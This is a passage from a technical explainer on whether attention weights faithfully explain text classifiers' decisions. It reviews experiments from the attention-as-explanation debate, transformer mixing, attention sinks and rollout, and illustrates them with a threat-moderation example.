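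The other objection is that a prediction can have more than one explanation. A classifier might flag a longer post, such as "we will make them pay, we will burn it down", because of either half alone. Highlighting either half would then give a true reason for the label, and finding the second reason would not make the first false. Jain and Wallace anticipated this objection. They hold that a model should highlight every plausible explanation in such cases, but accept that some users may be content with one sufficient reason.

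This defence works well for a post that contains two threats. It is harder to apply to "was", which is not evidence about a film. A defender could argue, probably correctly, that the hidden state at "was" contains information about "waste" from the neighbouring words. But the hidden state at "waste" then also contains information from its neighbours, so the reader cannot be sure that the attention weight there reflects the word "waste" itself.

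In the even example, the two sides are answering different questions. Because θ · h_t is equal at every position, "pay" does supply half of the logit, and the highlight correctly shows how the classifier put its logit together. But moving the weight from "pay" to "we" would not change the logit, so the highlight does not show what made the difference between "threat" and "no threat". An answer to either question could be called an explanation. A reviewer deciding whether to suspend an account most likely wants the second, and for that purpose the existence of another set of weights does count against the highlight, even if it does not make the highlight false.

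Wiegreffe and Pinter come close to conceding this. They argue that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it only has to be plausible. But they think it is reasonable to demand uniqueness when an explanation is meant to show how the model gets from inputs to outputs, because if one model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, its attention does not reveal how the inputs led to the output. They dispute whether Jain and Wallace had shown that such a model exists, rather than only finding substitute weights for individual texts.

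### Training the adversary

So they tried to build one. They trained a whole new LSTM classifier to imitate the predictions of the ordinary one while keeping its attention weights as far away as possible:

```
loss = (difference in predicted probability) − λ · KL(new weights ‖ ordinary weights)
```

KL is the divergence used to calculate the JSD, and λ sets how strongly training favors different weights. The new classifier has one set of parameters for the whole collection, so it cannot tailor its weights to each text as the search did.

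The table compares this test's results with those of the other tests Wiegreffe and Pinter ran. All the main figures are F1 scores, and the adversary is the one with λ = 0.001.

| | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, even weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, adversary (JSD from ordinary weights) | 0.690 (0.65) | 0.938 (0.58) | 0.815 (0.62) | 0.905 (0.62) |
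| No-context model, even weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| No-context model, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| No-context model, weights from ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| No-context model, weights from adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversary in *Attention is not not Explanation* often changed the attention weights substantially with little or no loss in performance. On long film reviews, its weights had a JSD of 0.62 from the original ones, not far below the maximum, and it classified as well as the original model. Its score fell by 0.016 on short reviews and not at all on anemia. Only the diabetes score fell much, and even there a milder adversary with a JSD of 0.41 matched the original F1 of 0.775. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of their curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They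 also say the earlier paper considerably exaggerated the extent of the effect, because its text-by-text search moved further from the original weights for a smaller change in the predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate the difference between the search used by Jain and Wallace and their own trained adversary with a line from a review, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The search could put all the attention weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still had to spread it, leaving several words with weights above 0.1.

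The later *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes an attempt to train the same kind of adversary for question answering and natural language inference, but the method failed to produce different weights on those tasks. Attention may therefore be unusually easy to manipulate in simple classification of a single text, such as threat detection. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) demonstrates that developers can also deliberately train a model to show misleading attention.

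Some variation in attention weights is normal, because two training runs on the same data start from different random numbers and never produce quite the same model. To measure this variation, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight ordinary models on each collection, using different random seeds. The weights stayed surprisingly similar from run to run on short film reviews but varied widely on summaries for patients without diabetes. The large distances that the search reached on those summaries therefore seem less remarkable.

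This result can also support the opposite conclusion. If the weights on a text change with the random seed while the label stays the same, the highlighting a reviewer sees depends partly on chance in training. Each of the eight highlights might still be faithful to its own model. But a platform that retrains its threat classifier every month could show its moderators a different "reason" for the same verdict on the same post, and they could not tell that only the seed had changed.

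The last four rows of the table come from the test that speaks most clearly for attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights that an LSTM had computed for each text, froze them, and made a no-context model use them in both training and testing. The no-context model cannot carry information from one word to another, so it can only do well if the weights point to words that indicate the label by themselves. With the ordinary LSTM's weights it did better than with weights it had learned on its own, and on long reviews it matched the full LSTM. The adversary's weights were mostly useless to it. On short reviews they were far worse than even weights, at 0.592 against 0.812. (Anemia is an exception, which they trace partly to an adversary that had stayed closer to the ordinary weights.)

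This shows that ordinary attention weights are not arbitrary. They tend to fall on words that carry the label, and substitute weights that work in the LSTM generally do not. It also explains why highlights so often look sensible. But this is evidence about which words help predict the label, whereas a reviewer wants to know which words the LSTM used for this post. The adversary shows how much these can differ, since it labelled the short reviews almost as well as the original even though its weights did not help a model without context. Presumably its hidden states had collected the information from elsewhere in the sentence. The frozen weights also came from a network that had processed the whole text and learned from the labels, so the pattern of weights could pass on some of that network's prediction.

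### Removing weights until the label changes

Swapping weights around does not show what happens when the highlighted part is removed from the calculation. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some attention weights to zero, scaled up the rest to sum to 1 again, and reran only the output layer. They describe this as the lowest standard that attention could be expected to meet. It tests only whether a weight reflects the importance of the hidden state it directly multiplies, not the importance of a word in the input.

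Serrano and Smith used larger collections with more labels. These were questions sorted into ten topics, and film, product and business reviews sorted by rating into five or ten classes. Some of their models were flat, with one attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, first combining words into a vector for each sentence, then using a second attention layer to combine the sentences. In these models, they removed weights only from the second layer. Their documents averaged between 4 and 16 sentences.

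Removing the sentence with the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. Where it didn't, the two weights tended to be nearly equal. These results are consistent with attention reflecting importance, but the difference in effect was often small. Even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect. In the recurrent hierarchical models, neither removal changed the predicted label in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the collection, so removing the top-weighted sentence changed the label in at most 16%.

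Repetition could explain much of this. If a question mentions sport in three sentences, the model can lose any one of them and still label the question "sports". Serrano and Smith therefore removed weights cumulatively, from the largest down, until the label changed. A good ranking should change the label after few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random order and with rankings by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight and by the product of gradient and weight.

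The attention order often did better than the random order but clearly worse than the gradient order. In all 16 models with an encoder (a recurrent or convolutional layer under the attention), the label changed sooner under the gradient order at least 1.6 times as often as it did under the attention order. In ten of the 16, the gradient order gave a smaller set than the attention order for more than half of the test documents. Serrano and Smith's argument requires only that a smaller set exists, since this proves that the attention order included parts the decision didn't need or placed the decisive parts late. They don't claim that gradients give the correct ranking.

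In several of the flat models, removing words in order of attention weight, highest first, changed the label only after a large part of the text was gone, and these texts often have hundreds of words. The softmax gives most of its weight to a few positions, so the last words removed had tiny weights, and a highlight would have shown them as white. Serrano and Smith conclude that in many cases the heavily weighted positions were not the reason for the decision.

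The result depends strongly on the layer below the attention. With a convolutional encoder, which combines each word only with the two words on either side, labels changed much earlier than with a recurrent one. With no encoder they changed earlier still, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern using a different method, based on correlations, so this is one of the firmer results in the literature.

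Wiegreffe and Pinter ran no test that directly addresses this experiment, and their main objection has less force against it. Zeroing a weight is still an artificial change, but it doesn't let the experimenter tune 179 numbers to get a desired result. It would be sensible to run their uniform baseline first, since a model that doesn't need learned attention will probably also tolerate losing its largest weight. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a test based on changes in the winning label would miss a heavily weighted part that mattered by pushing towards another label. They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance. All of this would need testing again on a threat classifier with only two labels.

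### Why a single text is the weak case

If the value of attention as an explanation depends on the model, we need to know which models it fails for. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) proposes an answer that is directly relevant to moderation. It divides tasks by whether the attention weights depend on anything besides the text being weighted. In question answering they also depend on the question, and in translation on the words produced so far. When a model classifies a single text, they depend only on that text.

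A threat classifier that reads one post at a time belongs in the last group. Vashishth and colleagues argue that its attention layer amounts to a gate, a common component that computes a number from a vector and multiplies the vector by it:

```
gate:       output_t = h_t · sigmoid(g(h_t))
attention:  output_t = h_t · softmax(g(h))_t,   g(h_t) = cᵀ tanh(W h_t + b)
```

The vector c is the fixed query. Vashishth and colleagues infer that the weights in these models are not really attention and do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

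The inference goes further than the algebra supports. A gate determines which hidden states reach the output layer, so calling the attention layer a gate does not by itself make its weights uninformative. Using a softmax instead of a sigmoid also matters a little, because it makes the positions compete for a fixed total. The case that attention does not explain predictions therefore has to rest on the experiments.

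Vashishth and colleagues replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones, either from the start of training or only after it ended. They also shuffled the learned weights of the trained model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of their recurrent models with additive attention.

| Task | Accuracy with learned weights | Even weights from the start | Even weights after training | Shuffled after training |
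|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Long film reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| News articles | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Business reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Question answering on CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |

The difference between tasks with one text and tasks with two is large, but some of it comes from how the models are built. In the inference model, which classifies the relation between two sentences, the output layer receives a weighted average of the first sentence only, so the second can affect the result only through the attention weights. Making the weights equal removes that influence, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what chance would give with three possible answers. This shows that attention carries information the model needs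 in that design, but not that a person could read the reason for an answer from the weights.

We can learn more about highlights from the single-text rows. A model trained with even weights does almost as well as one with learned attention, which agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter. But evening out the weights of a finished model lowered scores by 6.3 points on long film reviews and on business reviews. These models had come to rely on attention to some degree, even though they could have learned to do without it. A developer who runs only the uniform baseline could miss this reliance. Scores fell by less than a point on short reviews and news articles, which are closer in length to a social-media post.

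Vashishth and colleagues also showed annotators a mix of 100 long film reviews with their original attention weights and 100 with shuffled weights, and asked whether the highlighted words, the three with the largest weights, were relevant to the prediction. The annotators found the highlights meaningful in 84% of the reviews with original weights and 12% of those with shuffled weights. The classifier was right on 91% of the first group and still right on 84% of the second. In a simple question-answering task, shuffling ruined the highlights too, but it also cut the share of correct answers from 98% to 24%.

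The film-review result is troubling for a review team. The highlights made sense to people most of the time, and the annotators agreed closely with one another, but the classifier kept nearly all of its accuracy without the sensible weights. Although people had good reason to find the highlights convincing, they had little reason to conclude that the label depended on them.

This does not settle the matter for every threat classifier, for two reasons. First, the diabetes summaries are also single texts, yet Wiegreffe and Pinter found that learned attention raised F1 by 0.07 on them. Those documents average 1,858 words, so an even split of attention would give a few decisive words very little weight. So length and the presence of telltale words probably matter too, not only the number of texts. Second, the gate argument does not extend to transformers, where every position supplies its own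 query. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled attention weights inside BERT, performance fell substantially on single texts too. This shows that BERT depends on its attention, but with 144 heads it is much less clear which weights to display.

### Premises still in dispute

By 2022 the argument had produced a large literature, which Bibal and colleagues surveyed. Several later papers support the critics' experimental results. For example, Mohankumar and others also shuffled the attention weights on top of LSTMs in four kinds of task and saw little change in the output. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what would count as evidence.

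Later work has questioned even the correlation test, which both sides accepted in 2019. Neely and others (2021) compared attention with LIME and several gradient- and SHAP-based methods and found only slight agreement among any of them. They concluded that agreement with other methods should not be a criterion. If so, a low τ is weaker evidence against attention than it seemed. But Jain and Wallace had found that gradients and leave-one-out agreed more closely with each other than attention did with either, so the answer may depend on which methods and models one compares. Bibal and colleagues note that researchers often use gradients or LIME as a stand-in for ground truth, although other work has shown that both can mislead. They consider how to evaluate faithfulness an open question.

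Altering attention weights is also controversial. Ju and others (2021) agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter and go further, arguing that a model with manipulated weights is no longer a trained model and that manipulating it is meaningless. A critic can answer that engineers often learn what a part does by changing it, and that the objection does not apply to the adversarial model, which is retrained. The dispute then returns to whether a second model with different weights reveals anything about the first.

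Grimsley and others (2020) argue that attention weights alone cannot causally explain a model's behaviour, because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model. They suggest looking for non-causal explanations instead, such as mathematical ones. These might satisfy a researcher who wants to describe how the network is organised, but they offer little to someone appealing a suspension, who is asking the causal question of whether the classifier would have flagged the post without a particular word.

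Researchers also disagree about whether explanations need to be faithful at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that their results do not invalidate work that uses attention to provide plausible rationales. Such rationales do have uses. For example, a highlight can help a moderator find the relevant line in a long post. But the same highlight becomes a problem when it goes into a case file as the reason for the decision. Bibal and colleagues want explanations to be both plausible and faithful, and they cite Liu and others (2020), who thought the debate premature because the field had no good way to define or evaluate an explanation.

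*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raises a more practical doubt, asking why researchers should use attention to explain models when other attribution methods exist. Bibal and colleagues answer that models already learn attention to improve performance, so it would be convenient if it could explain them too. They add that the dispute has prompted researchers to design attention that explains better. Convenience is a reason to run the tests on a given classifier, and Wiegreffe and Pinter would agree. Their summary in AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) warns against a one-size-fits-all stance and encourages researchers to reach a separate conclusion for each task and model.

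## Whether a weight on a position is a weight on a word

In the 2019 experiments, attention agreed best with other measures of importance when the classifier had no recurrent layer beneath the attention. Without one, the hidden state at "pay" depends only on that word, so a weight on the position is also a weight on the word. A recurrent layer weakens this link, and each layer of a transformer weakens it further.

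Attention weights don't show how much an LSTM has mixed other words into each hidden state. This mixing is one reason *The elephant in the interpretability room* recommends attribution methods such as gradients, which usually follow the whole path from a word's vector to the output. The paper also cites Mohankumar and others, who found that an LSTM's hidden states are often very similar, which may be why shuffling the weights changed so little in many of the 2019 tests.

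### How much of "pay" is left in a transformer

For transformers there are measurements. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out how strongly each hidden state in BERT responds to a small change in each input word, and turned the responses into shares:

```
share of word i in position j = ‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖
```

Here x_i is the input vector of word i, e_j is the hidden state at position j in some layer, and the double bars denote vector length. On 408 texts averaging 58 tokens (words or pieces of words), a word's median share in its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own word in 30% of positions.

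An even split over 58 tokens would give each one 1.7%, so the word at a position still counts for far more than a typical word elsewhere in the text. Nearby words supply more of the rest than distant words do. Brunner and colleagues also recovered the original word from 93% of the last layer's hidden states, using a learned linear map and a search for the nearest input word. The two results are compatible because recovery only requires the mapped vector to be closer to "pay" than to any other word in the same text, which can be true even when most of the vector comes from other words. It is therefore fair to label the position "pay", but a weight there also multiplies a good deal of information from other words.

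In each layer, a transformer adds the old vector at a position to what attention has gathered for it (the residual connection), then rescales the sum (layer normalization). Attention weights describe only the gathered part. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) splits each position's new vector into what comes from other positions and what comes from the position itself. Going by the raw weights, other positions supply an average of 97.1% of the new vector in the base-size BERT. Once the residual connection, the normalization and the lengths of the vectors are included, the average drops to 18.8%.

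This result seems to contradict the strong mixing that Brunner and colleagues found because the two papers add up effects differently. Brunner and colleagues add the lengths of many separate effects. Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors from all the other positions before measuring the length, so contributions that point in opposite directions cancel. Their figure also covers only one layer at a time and leaves out the feed-forward network that follows attention in every layer. The mixing it measures would compound over twelve layers. Both papers studied BERT before any training on a specific task, so the figures could be different for a fine-tuned threat classifier.

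The usual transformer highlight shows the opening marker's attention weights from the last layer, where "pay" might have a weight of 0.50. That is half of the weight in what attention adds to the marker's vector in this one layer, and on average attention adds the smaller part of the new vector. The rest is the marker's old vector, which already holds information from eleven earlier layers whose weights the highlight doesn't show.

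A smaller problem is that BERT's software splits rarer words into pieces, each with its own position, and a display has to rejoin them. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) did this for about 8% of the words in its data, adding up the weights on each word's pieces so that the total across all words remained 1. If a display averaged them instead, a slur in three pieces, each with a weight of 0.10, would score 0.10 instead of 0.30 and look lighter than "them" at 0.18. The software probably splits misspellings and coded slurs more often than ordinary words, so the choice between adding and averaging matters more for threats than it did for grammar.

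### The length of the vector behind the weight

Even if every position held only its own word, the weight would be one of two factors. A weight of 0.50 on a very short vector adds little to the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector:

```
output of a head at i        = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j),   f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O
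contribution of position j   = ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ = α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖
```

W_V and b_V produce the value vector, and W_O maps it back to the size of a hidden state. In the base-size BERT, the length of f(x) typically varied by about 22% around its average within a head. In the most uneven head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

Variation of 22% would leave "pay" at 0.50 well ahead of "them" at 0.18, but it could easily reverse the order of two words at 0.20 and 0.18. The effect is more systematic for common words. The rarer a word was in BERT's training text, the longer its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75), while frequency had almost no relation to the attention weight (0.06). BERT thus seems to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their vectors. A highlight based on weights alone does not show this, so it would probably overstate the importance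 of "we" and "them". A classifier fine-tuned on extremist posts, where plural pronouns are informative, might have learned to lengthen those vectors again, but one would have to measure them to find out.

Some independent evidence supports counting the vector's length. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues extracted more accurate word alignments from weighted lengths than from weights alone. Length is still an incomplete measure for a classifier, because a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the output, and two long vectors can cancel each other out.

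### When different weights give exactly the same output

The weights a head computes are sometimes only one of infinitely many sets that would produce the same output. For example, if the value vectors of three words are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A heatmap would shade the middle word darkest for the first set and lightest for the second, although the rest of the network would receive the same input from the head in both cases.

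Brunner and colleagues proved when this must happen. A head turns n weights into a vector with d_v independent numbers at most, where d_v is the length of a value vector. If there are more weights than numbers to match, some of the weights are free to change:

```
free directions ≥ n − d_v        (weights may take any value)
free directions ≥ n − d_v − 1    (weights must still sum to 1)
```

Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in a free direction also keeps them positive. In the example above, n is 3 and d_v is 1, which leaves one free direction. In the base-size BERT, d_v is 64, so alternative weights must exist for any text of 66 or more positions.

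Many posts are shorter than that. A tweet of about 20 words will usually stay below the limit even after the software has added its markers and split some words, so this proof is no reason to distrust its highlight. The proof does apply to long posts and threads. Below the limit, different weights will normally change the head's output, but they can still lead to the same label, as Jain and Wallace showed for recurrent classifiers. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to Jain and Wallace's search also holds here, since the trained model only ever computes one of the possible sets of weights.

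As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that has no influence on the head's output. The remainder, which they call effective attention, is identical to ordinary attention in texts of fewer than 64 tokens and resembles it less as texts get longer. Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so it doesn't suit a display designed to show shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant, "efficient" attention, whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The length of the value vector may not be the only limit that matters, since *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the size of the key vector is also important.

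### Attention sinks

In longer texts, effective attention removed a large peak of weight on the separator, a marker that BERT's software places at the end of each text. Clark and colleagues had noticed this peak in Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. More than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator. If attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens, two separators would get about 1.6% of it. Attention concentrated on the opening marker in earlier layers and on full stops and commas in the deepest ones.

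Clark and colleagues suspected that a head puts most of its weight on the separator when it has nothing to contribute. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and it puts most of its weight on the separator for words that are not nouns. They checked this with gradients and found that, from layer 5 on, changing the weight on the separator would barely change BERT's output. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that the separator's vector tends to be shorter the more weight it gets (a rank correlation of −0.69), so a large weight adds very little.

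Generative language models show the same pattern at the beginning of the text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named it the "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, they found heavy weight on the first token in every layer above the bottom two. To test whether the meaning of the first tokens mattered, they compared three versions of a larger Llama-2 model on a book. With the first four tokens dropped from memory, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. It was 5.40 with those tokens kept and 5.60 with four line breaks in their place. Accurate prediction evidently depends on having tokens in those positions, but hardly on which tokens they are.

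Their explanation is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is convenient because all later positions can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that attention never updates this token, since it has no earlier positions to attend to, which makes it a stable place for surplus weight.

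*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves the intuition for one task, in which the model must output the average of the preceding content when a trigger token appears and zero at every other position. Any one-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention weight on the first token wherever there is no trigger. In deeper models, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer, at some position. When Ran-Milo replaced the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1, the model solved the task without a sink. The task is artificial, but some heads in real models behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites a head in Google's Gemma 7B that is active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code and inactive on ordinary prose.

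Some researchers dispute that sinks do nothing. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites both the view that a sink limits how much information is mixed and a recent argument that it carries global information that shapes the output. The theorem doesn't settle this, because a sink that is necessary for one task may also have other functions in a real model.

How the software handles the markers matters most for a highlight. Suppose the markers have a weight of 0.90 and the five words of "we will make them pay" share the other 0.10 in the same proportions as before, so that "pay" has 0.05. If the software drops the markers and rescales the rest, "pay" rises to 0.50, and the reviewer sees the word as dark as if the head had been fully active. If the developer rescales each head before averaging the heads, dormant heads count as much as active ones. *A Primer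 in BERTology* (2020) notes that many studies exclude the markers, and warns that conclusions from the remaining weights are unsafe if attention to the markers matters when the model runs. Dropping the markers also leaves the punctuation, so a full stop could be the darkest item in a post.

### Choosing a layer and a head

The 144 attention heads of a base-size BERT distribute their weight very differently. Clark and colleagues found four that put more than half of their weight on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next one. Highlights based on any of these nine heads would depend mostly on word order. Highlights usually show the opening marker's attention weights in the last layer. Before fine-tuning, the entropy of those weights, a measure of their spread, averaged 3.89, which is about as wide as an even split over 49 tokens, so they single out very little.

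Averaging the heads is also a choice that can change which word is darkest. Suppose one head gives "pay" 0.50 and "them" 0.30, while another gives "pay" 0.05 and "them" 0.30. "Them" is darkest if the developer averages the heads (0.30 against 0.275), but "pay" is darkest if the developer takes the maximum (0.50 against 0.30). In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) identify these as the two most common ways to combine heads and warn that they can lead to very different explanations.

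The choice of layer matters at least as much. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They compared the marker's attention with a deletion test that replaced one token at a time with a placeholder. The rank correlation between the two was 0.69 for the first layer, −0.11 for the third and 0.29 for the sixth. Agreement also varied a lot between sentences, with standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.5. Although the model was right 96% of the time, a highlight based on its third layer would have been useless on average.

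### Attention rollout

To deal with mixing, Abnar and Zuidema proposed tracing attention back through all the layers to the input words. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer, makes room for the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

```
layer l    Â_l = ½ A_l + ½ I
rollout    R   = Â_L · Â_(L−1) · … · Â_1
```

A_l is the table of averaged weights in layer l, and I is the identity matrix, which represents each position keeping its own vector. The marker's row of R has one number for each input word.

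A two-layer example shows what rollout corrects. In layer 1, the position of "pay" gives 0.60 of its weight to "them" and 0.40 to itself. Accounting for the residual connection changes these weights to 0.30 and 0.70. In layer 2, the marker gives the position of "pay" a weight of 0.50, which the same adjustment halves to 0.25. By this route, rollout credits the word "pay" with 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175 and "them" with 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. An ordinary highlight would credit all of the position's weight to the word "pay".

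Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, a method related to rollout that treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest possible flow from each word. The table gives the rank correlations in the last layer.

| Model and comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, deletion test | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
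| Film-review sentiment, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Rollout was a great improvement on the verb-number task, where one noun usually determines the answer. On film reviews, the task most like labelling posts, all three methods were close to useless by this measure, though that test covered only 100 examples.

Some of the difficulty comes from the rollout formula, which leaves out the value and output matrices, the normalization and the feed-forward networks (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*). Rollout therefore counts the large weight on a sink in full, even though the vectors it multiplies are short. Its even split between a position's old vector and new information is also a guess. In BERT, this split implies that other positions supply 48.6% of a position's new vector, but Kobayashi and colleagues measured 18.8%.

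Biccari and colleagues also showed that all rows of R are nearly the same when the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half of the largest total difference between any two rows, is small. The coefficient shrank with depth in their models, which predicted age from blood measurements. In a deep threat classifier that behaved the same way, rollout would produce almost the same shading for the marker's row as for the row of "we". The pattern could still pick out certain words, but it would reveal little about what the marker in particular had collected. The shading would also be identical for "threat" and "no threat", because, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, rollout estimates contributions in the same way whichever class has the highest logit.

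### A model in which the weight does belong to the word

If mixing were the only problem, attention would be a good explanation in a model that had none. Lopardo and colleagues studied such a model mathematically, although they chose it for its simplicity. It has a single attention layer directly on top of the word vectors, followed by a linear output layer, so the value vector v_t contains only the word at position t and its place in the text. For one head, with θ as the output layer's weights, their two main results become:

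```
gradient   ∂f/∂e_t = α_t W_vᵀθ + (α_t/√m) · θ·(v_t − v̄) · W_kᵀq
LIME       score_t ≈ 3/2 · (α_t θ·v_t − α′_t θ·v′_t)
```

Here e_t is the word's input vector, v̄ is the weighted average of all value vectors, and q is the marker's query, which has length m. W_v and W_k produce the values and keys. The first term of the gradient is the word's effect through its value vector. The second arises because changing the word also changes its key, and therefore the attention weight. In the LIME formula, v′_t is the value vector of the placeholder that LIME substitutes for a removed word, and α′_t is the weight the position would have if every word were a placeholder.

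Both expressions contain α_t, which helps explain why attention and gradients agreed fairly well in the 2019 models without a recurrent layer. Both also contain θ, which attention leaves out. If "pay" has a weight of 0.50 and θ·v_t is 0.2, the product is 0.10. A placeholder with a weight of 0.20 and a θ·v′_t of 0.5 also gives 0.10. LIME's score for "pay" is then about zero, although the highlight shows it as the darkest word. The approximation is for longer texts than this one, with no repeated words, but it fitted actual LIME scores well on a 99-token review that did repeat some. In one illustrative review, attention ranked "popular" first whether the heads were averaged or the maximum was taken, but neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods did.

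Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more valuable insights than attention. Their formulas show that attention omits something essential even in the most favourable case. The formulas are weaker evidence that LIME is the right replacement, because in this model a developer could display α_t θ·v_t directly, without an approximation. A real transformer adds many layers and non-linear steps, and Lopardo and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over. Some researchers would rather supplement attention than abandon it. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, accept that the weights do not directly determine the output, but argue that they become informative when combined with gradients.

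### Language models as moderators

A developer can also use a general language model as the threat classifier. The prompt contains the platform's rules, perhaps some examples, and the post. The model then writes its verdict. The obvious row of attention weights to display is the one for the last position of the prompt, because the model produces its next word from that position.

Very little of that row's weight may fall on the post. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and others in which a model with 15 billion parameters sent 46.7% of its attention to the first token, averaged over all layers, and 83% in one layer. If a prompt has 2,000 tokens and the rest of the weight is spread evenly, a post of 20 tokens gets about half a percent in total. A highlight restricted to the post would have to magnify these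 weights nearly 200 times for them to add up to 100%. The prompt also has many more tokens than the value vectors in a typical head have dimensions, so many other sets of weights would produce the same output.

The order of the prompt matters too, because each position in such a model can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The vector at "we" contains nothing about "pay", but every position after the post can hold information about all of it. If the instruction to answer "threat" or "no threat" comes after the post, the last position may get its information about the post from the instruction's vectors. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the verdict may depend mainly on that reasoning. In either case, a low weight on the post would not show that the post had little influence.

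Rollout does not obviously help. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in generative models it would favour the first tokens unless it were corrected for how many tokens each position can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) reports that an attempt to adapt rollout to such models had an average precision of 23.1 on questions about text passages, against 73.7 for a method based on altering the attention and observing the effect on the output.

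Attention over a prompt can still help an engineer. It shows where information could have passed directly in a given head, and it might reveal a head that links a clause in the rules to a phrase in the post, much as Clark and colleagues found heads that link verbs to objects. The engineer could then alter that head and see whether the verdict changes. However, none of the measurements above comes from a model moderating posts, so how useful this would be in practice is unknown.

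Shading words by attention also requires access to the weights. A team that runs the model on its own machines can record them, but a team that uses a provider's interface cannot if the interface returns only text, or text with token probabilities. That team could ask the model which words decided the verdict, but the answer would be more generated text, with the same weakness as the written justifications that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. It could also resubmit the post without "pay" and compare the verdicts, which requires no access to the model's internals.

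## Whether a highlighted word counts for or against a label

Running the classifier again on the post without "pay" would also show whether the word raised or lowered the score for "threat". Attention weights can't show this because they are never negative. Even if each weight reflected only the word at its position, the word with the darkest highlight could have pushed the classifier away from "threat".

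In the recurrent classifier, each hidden state h_t adds θ · h_t to the logit per unit of attention weight. Suppose θ · h_t is 0.5, 0.5, 1.0, 3.0 and −0.2 at the five positions of "we will make them pay".

| Word at the position | Attention weight | θ · h_t | Contribution to the threat logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| we | 0.07 | 0.5 | +0.03 |
| will | 0.07 | 0.5 | +0.03 |
| make | 0.18 | 1.0 | +0.18 |
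| them | 0.18 | 3.0 | +0.55 |
| pay | 0.50 | −0.2 | −0.10 |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 0.70, which gives a probability of 0.67 and the label "threat". "Them" contributes more than three quarters of the logit, although the display shades it no darker than "make". "Pay", the darkest word, lowers the logit, so a reviewer would be wrong to tell the author that the system flagged the post because of that word.

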